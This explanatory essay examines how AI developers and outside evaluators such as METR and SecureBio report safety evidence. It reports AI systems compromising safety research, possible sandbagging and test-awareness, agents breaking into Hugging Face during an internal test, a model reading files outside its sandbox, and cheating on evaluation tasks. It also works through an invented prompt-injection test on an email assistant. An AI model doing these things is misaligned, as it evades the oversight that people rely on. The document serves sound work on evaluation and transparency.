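A developer can report every result and still mislead readers with its summary. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, checked the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for this problem. The team, led by Michael Riegler, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

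Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that several results got worse. Tests in the card by the British government's AI institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also less effective at blocking malicious instructions hidden in other material, and the model handled conversations about self-harm less well. The researchers say Anthropic disclosed these results quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and they consider this the clearest sign that it presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

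Readers need the two rates behind the sevenfold increase to interpret it, but Simula doesn't give them in its summary. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent and a rise from 10 to 70 percent are both sevenfold, but only the second would make the model useless for unsupervised safety research. Before repeating the figure, a journalist should check the card for both rates, the older model, and the exact task the institute used.

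Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a reader who doesn't know how often the older models tried can't tell how often to expect it from Opus 5.5.

The reassuring overall rating and the worse result can both be accurate, because Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A model may interfere with safety research more often without coming close to causing one. The criticism is about emphasis, since a laboratory that wants to use Mythos 5 for safety research needs the sevenfold figure more than the overall rating.

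Simula found declines in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's, and calls the problem common to frontier developers. thezvi was less critical of the GPT-5.5 card and judged the model's alignment similar to that of its predecessors. Simula also found that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI or Google about contamination and comparisons with other models, but criticises Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contaminated data.

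Another criticism concerned a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without users' knowledge. Anthropic has since changed what appears to be the same safeguard. In the card's list of revisions, Anthropic says that a new version of its safeguards passes requests about developing advanced language models to an Opus model, and that these safeguards are now the same kind as Fable 5's others.

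Anthropic's later summaries are more direct about declines. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 got worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5. The launch announcement is more flattering. In its opening paragraphs on safety, Anthropic highlights the best score of any model on its automated behavioural audit and admits only that its alignment testing "still has limits".

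### When the model recognises the test

Good behaviour in tests is less reassuring than it looks, even if the developer reports it fully and accurately, because a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. Bad behaviour remains informative, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test may well do so elsewhere.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs, suspects a test in 80 percent of them, and always behaves well when it does. All the misbehaviour then occurs in the other 20 percent of runs, where the rate is 5 percent. If real tasks rarely look like tests, users will encounter a rate about five times the published one. Under these assumptions, the developer can estimate the rate in real use by dividing the measured rate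 by the share of runs in which the model suspected nothing. As that share approaches zero, a test that finds no misbehaviour provides almost no evidence that the model will behave well in real use.

A model might also do badly on purpose in a test for dangerous abilities, known as sandbagging. That would directly undermine the CB-2 verdict, because the verdict depends on what the model failed to do.

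Developers disclose the problem in several ways. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers training runs in which the model mentions being graded, behaviour that affects the reliability of Anthropic's audit, and, in a separate passage, possible sandbagging. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

The simplest way to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested is to count how often it writes this in its reasoning. The count is a minimum, since the model may suspect a test without writing it down. It becomes less useful as models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best at this of the models it has tested, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

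A stronger method is to examine the model's internal activity, which Anthropic discusses over five pages in the same card. Researchers can look for patterns that accompany the idea of being tested, suppress them and run the test again. If misbehaviour rises, the original result was too favourable; otherwise it becomes more credible, provided the researchers found the right patterns.

Developers can also use evidence from real work. OpenAI had Astra continue tasks from its staff's records, which look less artificial than invented tasks. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 during ordinary use inside the company. Such monitoring finds only what the monitor recognises, but ordinary use gives the model fewer cues that it is being tested.

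The most useful disclosure would give the share of runs in which the model showed awareness that it was being tested, the rate of misbehaviour with and without that awareness, and the developer's estimate of the rate in real use. Readers can't correct any of the report's figures if they are told only that the model sometimes recognises tests.

### The whole body of evidence

Developers answer many of these criticisms by saying that no single test decides the matter. Anthropic formally adopted this position in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, the outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, the company now puts less emphasis on passing or failing a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. A practical reason was that Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of the concrete tests, so they could no longer rule anything out.

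The reply has merit because a short test can put a model on the wrong side of a line by chance, and a company that followed the result mechanically would sometimes release a dangerous model or withhold a harmless one. Judgement can also lead to more caution than the rules demand. *Section 1*, from the same outside summary, explains that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work because of its hacking ability, although the company's own framework did not require this.

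The danger of an overall judgement is that it can fit any result. thezvi complained that the autonomy tests for Opus 5 were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". Earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he had agreed with the decision to release that model but thought that "the process Anthropic uses is breaking down", and did not trust it to get the right answer for Opus 5.

A developer can weigh many kinds of evidence and still commit in advance to what would change its conclusion. Anthropic partly does this for AI research. In the Opus 5.5 summary, it argues that the model remains far from replacing its scientists and that internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Because a doubling is a definite quantity, Anthropic would find it hard to reach the same conclusion if the measures ever showed one. The summary gives no comparable figure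 for CB-2, though one could be as simple as a number of disqualifying weaknesses that must remain.

Anthropic's risk report lays out an argument more fully than its cards do. Anthropic divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knows about. A critic can then dispute one claim and check whether the conclusion still holds.

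Anthropic concludes that unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to produce misalignment through training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It regards each as making the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

That step is sound if the four supports fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss a dangerous flaw one time in five and their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. But if both miss it because the model recognises tests, the chance stays at one in five. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current one could share this weakness. A developer that relies on the whole body of evidence should therefore explain how independent its parts are, because the number of tests alone doesn't show this.

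### Harm before release

A report published at a model's release comes too late for risks that arise during training and internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, without any customer misusing a product. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and the early evidence on Astra had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent at every stage of training.

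OpenAI's later account also shows a weakness in reports that describe only the finished product. OpenAI tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. The agents evidently ran without those safeguards, so an accurate report on the product would have described a safer setup than the one that caused the damage.

Tests for dangerous abilities create this problem almost by design. The developer removes refusals and filters, supplies tools and encourages the model to attack, so if the barrier around the test fails, the model is at its most dangerous. In a milder case, an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it in the card.

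Anthropic states in a heading of its risk report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use of a model than from internal use. This is probably because staff may use a model earlier, with fewer restrictions, and closer to the company's own code and training systems. A card that focuses on customers would therefore cover the smaller part of this risk.

Risk reports partly fill the gap. Anthropic's August report includes notes on unreleased models and on the review of a new model before staff can use it. But an internal test can go wrong within days, and Anthropic expects to publish these reports only every three to six months.

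OpenAI published some information sooner. It warned in August that Astra might have Critical abilities, the day after concluding that it could not rule them out. On 1 September, it described what it had changed after the Hugging Face attack. During the two-week pause, it had isolated its training systems more strictly, controlled their network access and expanded monitoring. It had held back a large training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

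A fuller account of internal risk would give the date staff first used the model, the checks made before then, the safeguards during training and testing, and any incidents. Outside assessors can verify these details only with the developer's cooperation. Anthropic has disclosed some of them for Mythos Preview. According to *Section 1*, it made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review before internal use.

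## Judging third-party assessments

Developers often mention outside testers to support their conclusions. Those testers may have spent ten days sending requests to a model or eleven weeks with a company's internal data, and a reader can't tell which from their names. The mention's value as evidence depends on the kind of work the testers did and the terms they accepted.

### Who the outsiders are

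Some third-party assessors are testers hired by the developer. For instance, OpenAI recruited experts to try to get GPT-4 to give harmful answers before its launch. Such testers catch faults that staff would miss, but the developer decides what they examine and how much of their work to publish.

Independent evaluators, such as SecureBio and METR, choose their own methods and usually publish under their own names. They can evaluate some models without a company's permission. METR lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, 12 of which it marks as partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and cover DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download. No company could edit those three reports, but METR had to wait until the models were public and had no access to the developers' internal records.

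Government institutes can draw on secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack, but the public may see their results only in the developer's words. For example, Anthropic reported in its card the British institute's finding that Mythos 5 was more likely than older models to compromise safety research, and Anthropic decided how prominent to make that finding.

A reviewer can expose a weakness in a developer's argument without running any tests, even when every number in the argument is correct. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. It objected that a survey on model use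 had too small a sample and questions too coarse to show much about overall risk, and that earlier research had found people's answers to similar surveys unreliable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as checking a company's claims, and its compliance with a standard, through "deep, secure access to non-public information". Very little of the outside testing mentioned in model reports meets that definition. METR has said it never meant to claim that it had audited anything, so a journalist who calls its work an audit is overstating it.

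### Seven questions about a mention

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and his colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting the circumstances of an assessment. It covers who the assessors were, what they set out to test, what methods they used, what they had access to, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. They intend it for every type of assessment, as a supplement to model and system cards.

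SecureBio has published the principles it follows as an evaluator. These build on AEF-1, a standard that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Together, the checklist and the principles suggest seven questions:

1. Which version of the model did the outsiders test?
2. How long did they have?
3. What could they see?
4. Who paid them?
5. Who chose the tests?
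6. Who could edit the results or block publication?
7. Is there a separate report?

SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report.

Testers need time to draw out a model's best performance, so a short test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety than one that finds a dangerous ability is of that ability.

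Access ranges from "black-box", where testers can only send requests and read the answers, to "white-box", where they can examine the model's weights and extensive documentation. In between, a developer may share the model's unedited reasoning or a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Black-box access may be enough for a minor update to a model that outsiders have already tested thoroughly, but testers can't use it to check what a developer says about its staff, security or unreleased models.

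Readers can't judge an evaluator's independence by payment alone. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses whether it was paid and refuses any funding that depends on the result. An unpaid evaluator can still be under pressure, because it needs the company's cooperation for future assessments.

A developer that chooses the tests can avoid the ones its model would do badly on, and it can train for any tasks it has seen. SecureBio therefore keeps a *holdout set* of tasks that it shares with nobody. When a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the holdout set, it may have learned the shared ones. SecureBio also gives companies only summary scores, so they can't tell which tasks to improve on.

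The right to block publication affects every report written under it, including accurate ones. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in three models out of ten, and companies block two of those three reports. The public then sees eight reports, only one of which describes a serious fault, and would estimate the rate of serious faults at 12.5 percent instead of 30. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information before it publishes, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. If it has to withhold something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

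When an assessor publishes its own report, readers can check the developer's summary against it. For this reason, SecureBio publishes a report or statement alongside the company's when the subject is safe to discuss in public. It issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

### Two tests before release

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. The table lists the answers to the seven questions for both.

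| Question | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Opus 5.5 before release | The final version and a "railfree" one |
| Time | 10 business days | Not stated |
| Access | Requests through an API for the capability tests | Requests through an API, unedited reasoning, OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire on risk |
| Payment | None | None |
| Tests | Five tasks run by METR | METR's usual set of software tasks |
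| Editing | Anthropic could review and edit the text | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
| Separate report | Yes, with the text that METR approved for the card | Yes |

The Opus 5.5 card and METR's text address slightly different questions. Anthropic reports in the card that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of its pace, and adds that "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." METR describes its work as a preliminary evaluation of two claims: that Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its five tasks included a contest in training a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments.

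"Consistent with" is a weak phrase here. A test that found no dramatic acceleration would be consistent with research going 1.2 or 1.9 times as fast, but it couldn't establish that the true figure was below two. METR also wasn't trying to check any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The launch announcement is easier to misread. Anthropic writes that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. In the next sentence, it claims the best result so far on its own alignment audit. A reader could assume that METR also examined the model's alignment, but METR states that its summary doesn't attempt to assess it.

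METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. But Sol had cheated so often that METR did not trust its own measurement of the model's time horizon. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Its agreement with OpenAI therefore rested partly on evidence from OpenAI.

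METR also explains that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that OpenAI's approval process would check only for secrets. It reports that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. Yet OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still defends the arrangement because companies share more technical detail when they know it will stay private. That is a fair reason to check for secrets, but it doesn't justify a right to block conclusions, which a contract could exclude in one sentence.

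### The first Frontier Risk Report

A test at release covers a single model, but some of the danger comes from how a company uses unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their internal use of AI agents. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of private information about how staff used and monitored its models.

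METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that left out the rest. No company had the right to approve the public report. Each received a draft one week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information.

This gave METR more independence than it had when it tested Sol. METR still had to rely on the companies' goodwill, because any company could leave without public notice until it approved its first non-public fact, including if it disliked how the work was going. A reader who sees four names therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left.

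METR is unusually open about how this affected what it wrote. It set a relatively high bar for contesting a company's redactions. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it did not flag the loss of some interesting supporting details. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

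Most of these choices probably deprive the reader of little, since a careful writer would leave out a weak and marginal claim anyway. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss, because a hospital choosing between two suppliers would want to know which of them controls its own agents better. The hospital can't conclude that they are equally good just because the report doesn't compare them.

One reader's comment below the report, that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," is right about access but not about money. Donors fund METR, which takes no payment for these assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026. A legal right of access would reduce METR's dependence on the companies' cooperation, but more donations wouldn't.

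### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR says its second risk assessment exercise ran from August to October 2026. Those dates match its work on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

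This doesn't prove that the Opus 5.5 card was wrong. If AI caused just over half of the extra speed, it raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old one, and if it caused all of it, to 1.9 times. Both are below the doubling that Anthropic said it had not seen. But the interval extends well above two, and the old pace probably included some help from AI, since staff were already using it before October 2025. The result is much closer to a doubling than a reader of the card would have guessed.

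On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, whose wording Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty.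 According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which nobody could have discovered by testing the models.

The public can check very little of METR's own case. METR submitted about 100 pages and was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data, and quotes METR's view that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

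In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

His argument is convincing for research methods but weaker for measurements, because a rival can't copy a technique from a figure for how much time it saved. Yet KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, the figures a legislator would most want to see.

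The contract let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

A company's power to block or edit a review is also worth mentioning, even if the company didn't use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions stayed the same. The review is therefore a fair, if lightweight, account of what they thought, but a harsher review under the same terms might never have appeared.

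### Four levels of assurance

Outside assessments would be easier to interpret if each had a standard label for how much confidence it justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). At higher levels, auditors must examine more of the company and take less of what it tells them on trust.

AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of one system. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general.

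AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues consider this a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR hasn't given its assessments these labels, but on a plain reading, its tests of Opus 5.5 and Sol were no higher than AAL-1. The 11-week study had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and data on unreleased models. But it covered only one subject, while the full audit described in the paper covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Anthropic also decided which requests for data to grant, so METR couldn't have ruled out deception.

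Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. METR's verdict does this in effect, since it gives a date for the models it covers, 15 July, and makes no claim about later ones. To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also proposes a separate body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms.

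Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk, because anyone who steals an auditor's files may get several companies' secrets at once. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer can reasonably require outside auditors to work in secure offices on secure computers, but that is different from controlling their conclusions.

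In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. She fears that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' private judgement, and wants the evidence made public.

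Her objection applies mainly to conclusions about risk. An auditor can already check many facts, such as when staff first used a model, which safeguards were running at the time, or whether the company paused a training run, but nobody can yet certify in the same way that a catastrophe is unlikely. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that companies can't publish everything, because some details are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them. Both sides could accept companies publishing their measurements of risk and showing their methods only to auditors. The redactions in METR's November report, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, covered some measurements and some methods.

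### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and Illinois

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its first such team on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

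UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it considers them justified. These terms are better than those behind the November study. Under them, Anthropic might have had to leave in much of what it removed from that study, because the causes of faster research aren't obviously customer data, legal advice or architecture. This depends on how broadly Anthropic can interpret "architecture".

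Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, who work for a regulator with legal powers, METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

METR is also the only evaluator with this degree of access. UA.News describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. That requirement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that developers have no authority to conceal unfavourable findings. Readers of a SecureBio report on a Claude model should look for a statement of which rule applied.

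The public has seen little from the new arrangement so far. The misalignment review of 20 October and the study of 5 November both began under earlier agreements. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, includes no report from the embedded team. The list also shows that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. That was a short assignment on one subject, so it doesn't fulfil OpenAI's promise of a similar scheme.

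The White House accord of 29 September would extend outside checks to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A board committee could be useful because the auditor could report to it, not only to the managers whose work it is checking. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could appoint an auditor, restrict what the auditor sees and still claim to have complied.

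Illinois has gone further with SB 315, an audit law passed in 2026. Because the audit is a legal duty, companies can't withdraw silently, an option METR had to offer them in its first Frontier Risk Report. How much the public learns will still depend on who selects the auditor, what the auditor can demand to see and how much of the result the company must publish. An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework would be of little use if that framework is as ambiguous as OpenAI claimed its own was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

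## Writing a fuller report

A developer has most of the material for a fuller report before anyone starts writing. Its staff know which version they tested, which settings they used and which results worried them. The writer has to organize this material for both readers who have a few minutes and readers who have several days, and state plainly what is missing.

### Six parts in a fixed order

| Part | Contents | Main readers |
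|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain summary, two pages | Uses, risk classification, release decision, worst known failures, results that got worse | Public, journalists, buyers |
| 2. Table of claims | Every claim about safety, with its evidence | Legislators, buyers |
| 3. Full records | Training data, and one record for each test | Researchers, rival developers |
| 4. Outside assessments | The assessors' own text, with the terms they worked under | Legislators, researchers |
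| 5. List of withheld material | What the developer left out, why, and who has seen it | Researchers, officials |
| 6. Log of changes | Dated corrections, new tests and changed safeguards | Anyone quoting a figure |

The summary comes first because many readers will stop there. At two pages, or about a thousand words, it takes roughly four minutes to read. The drafter should write the summary last and label each sentence with the number of its row in the claims table, so that a journalist can look up the evidence. The summary should include results that got worse beside the improvements, in equally plain words.

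The claims table connects the scores to the conclusions. Each row gives one claim, the model version and safeguards it covers, the evidence, the result that would have overturned the claim, who checked it and what doubt remains. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst of OpenAI's biological tests of o1-preview, a 2024 model: "I can't tell if o1-preview meets OpenAI's definition of 'high risk.'" The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. If OpenAI had tried to fill in this table and been unable to name a result that would have overturned its claim, its staff would have noticed the problem before publication.

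The rows should have the same names and order in every report. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov and colleagues) found 947 section names, including 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence. With a fixed list, a row that the developer can't fill stays in the report, marked "not tested", "unknown" or "withheld". A buyer who sees "not tested" can run a test, while "withheld" means that someone already has the answer.

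Each test record should follow STREAM's criteria and identify exactly what the developer measured. *Evaluation Cards* has a useful method that traces each score through five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite ranking, the benchmark, the part of it and the scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. The data record can follow the open reports that IBM and Apertus have published.

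Developers usually summarise outside assessments in a sentence or two. They should print the assessors' text in full, followed by any reply. If the assessors recommended changes, the developer should also say which ones it made. One precedent is METR's October 2025 summary of its review of OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, a downloadable model. The summary covers both METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

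The log should keep every earlier version of the report available. It should record every safeguard change as well as corrections, because a refusal rate measured with the old filter no longer applies to the product. It should give the date of the next planned review and a contact for anyone who finds a safety problem.

Even a complete report on one model will contain little about how the company uses its other models internally. For misalignment risks, METR considers periodic assessments of the whole company much more promising than assessing a single model at release (*june 2026 progress report*, 2026). METR carries out such assessments, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its view. The claims table can link to the latest company-wide assessment and give its date.

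### One result at three depths

The following example is invented. Larch 2 is an assistant that reads and sends email for office workers. Its developer tested whether instructions hidden in incoming messages could make it send a confidential file to a stranger.

The public needs one sentence:

> In our tests, 3 in 100 emails with a hidden trick made Larch 2 send out a private file, so we recommend leaving on the setting that asks for your approval before it sends anything.

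A policymaker needs a paragraph:

> Attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant reads. We gave 400 such emails to Larch 2 with its usual safeguards on, and it sent out a confidential file in 12 cases (3 percent). Larch 1 did so in 28 cases (7 percent). Larch 2's rate is below the 5 percent limit we set before testing, but the margin of error runs from 1.7 to 5.2 percent, so the true rate could be slightly above the limit. One type of attack worked 7 times in 50. We therefore released Larch 2 with a default setting that requires the user to approve each message. We did not test attackers who change their method after a failure.

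A researcher needs the full record:

| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider with no special access sends an email to obtain confidential files |
| Version | Larch 2, build of 4 May, identical to the released build |
| Tasks | 400 emails in English, one hidden instruction each; eight types of attack, 50 emails per type |
| Sample | A supplier's invoice with white text telling the assistant to forward the latest contract; typical in difficulty |
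| Authors | Four of the developer's security engineers; two outsiders checked every email |
| Scoring | Software counts a success when the file leaves the mailbox; staff checked all 12 successes and 40 other runs and found no errors |
| Set-up | Developer's own harness; tools to search, attach and send; no web access; limit of 50,000 tokens; one attempt |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and a filter on incoming text; approval setting off during the test |
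| Main result | 12 of 400, or 3.0 percent (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.2) |
| Filter off | 46 of 400, or 11.5 percent (8.7 to 15.0) |
| Larch 1, filter on | 28 of 400, or 7.0 percent (4.9 to 9.9) |
| Worst type of attack | 7 of 50, or 14 percent (7.0 to 26.2) |
| Human baseline | None, because the test measures a safeguard and not a skill |
| Evaluation awareness | Reasoning mentioned a possible test in 31 runs, with no successes; 12 successes in the other 369 (3.3 percent) |
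| Limit set beforehand | 5 percent, recorded on 20 April; more than 20 successes would have delayed release |
| Not tested | Adaptive attackers, other languages, several emails that work together |
| Outside check | An evaluator read all 400 emails and reran 100, with 4 successes |
| Withheld | Wording of 392 emails; name of the worst type of attack |

The shorter versions leave out most of the record, but they should include anything that would change the reader's decision. The user has to decide whether to keep the approval setting, so the public sentence gives advice on that setting and leaves out the margin of error. The policymaker has to judge whether the developer kept to its own limit, and needs the margin of error because it extends past 5 percent.

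The full record also lets a researcher extend and question the developer's analysis. For example, the researcher can calculate that, if attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 50 emails has a 78 percent chance of obtaining at least one file from a user who has turned off the approval setting. The researcher may also object that the stated interval is too narrow because the 50 emails of each type resemble one another.

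*Evaluation Cards* already works this way on a large scale. Its research mode lists missing settings by name, and its summary mode describes the same gap in a sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Both modes use the same record, so the simple version stays consistent with the detailed one. Each benchmark summary also has three fixed notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for.

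### What earlier proposals add

Someone writing a fuller report can take most of the headings from three earlier proposals, but none of them provides a way to check whether the developer's answers are true.

In the *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues weight topics by priority. They give 25 percent of the marks to safety evaluation, 20 percent to critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and only 5 percent to hardware, software and energy. Software searches for public documents on a model, then three language models label each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars.

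Developers lost the most points on three subjects, each worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models. They lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. A drafter who wants to improve on current practice could begin with these subjects. It is less certain how many subsections the scoring scheme has, because Mamirov and colleagues describe 23 but their table lists 36.

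These marks measure whether information is present and detailed, so a developer could invent a thorough set of test results and get full marks. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies may write to raise their scores, but answer that superficial statements earn less and that comparisons over time will expose selective disclosure. These safeguards help against padding but not against a detailed falsehood. Scores also depend heavily on which questions are asked. xAI reached about 80 percent on this scheme but scored 14 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The two projects looked at different documents, and the index has many more questions about data, computing and labour.

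A second proposal, from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is a "safety card" for models that people can download and modify. It covers a model's origins and the gaps in its testing. The developer names every earlier model that influenced the new one, including any that generated training examples or graded its answers, because the new model may also have picked up their patterns of refusal. The card then describes how people or other models trained the new model to behave safely, and how it responded to direct harmful requests, role play and gradual pressure over several turns.

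Chae and colleagues make benchmarks optional on this card but strongly recommend a list of known failures and untested areas. The card also carries a warning that its safety findings apply to one release only, since anyone who retrains the model may weaken its safeguards. The card was not designed for closed models, whose developers control access, but its sections on origins and gaps would suit them just as well.

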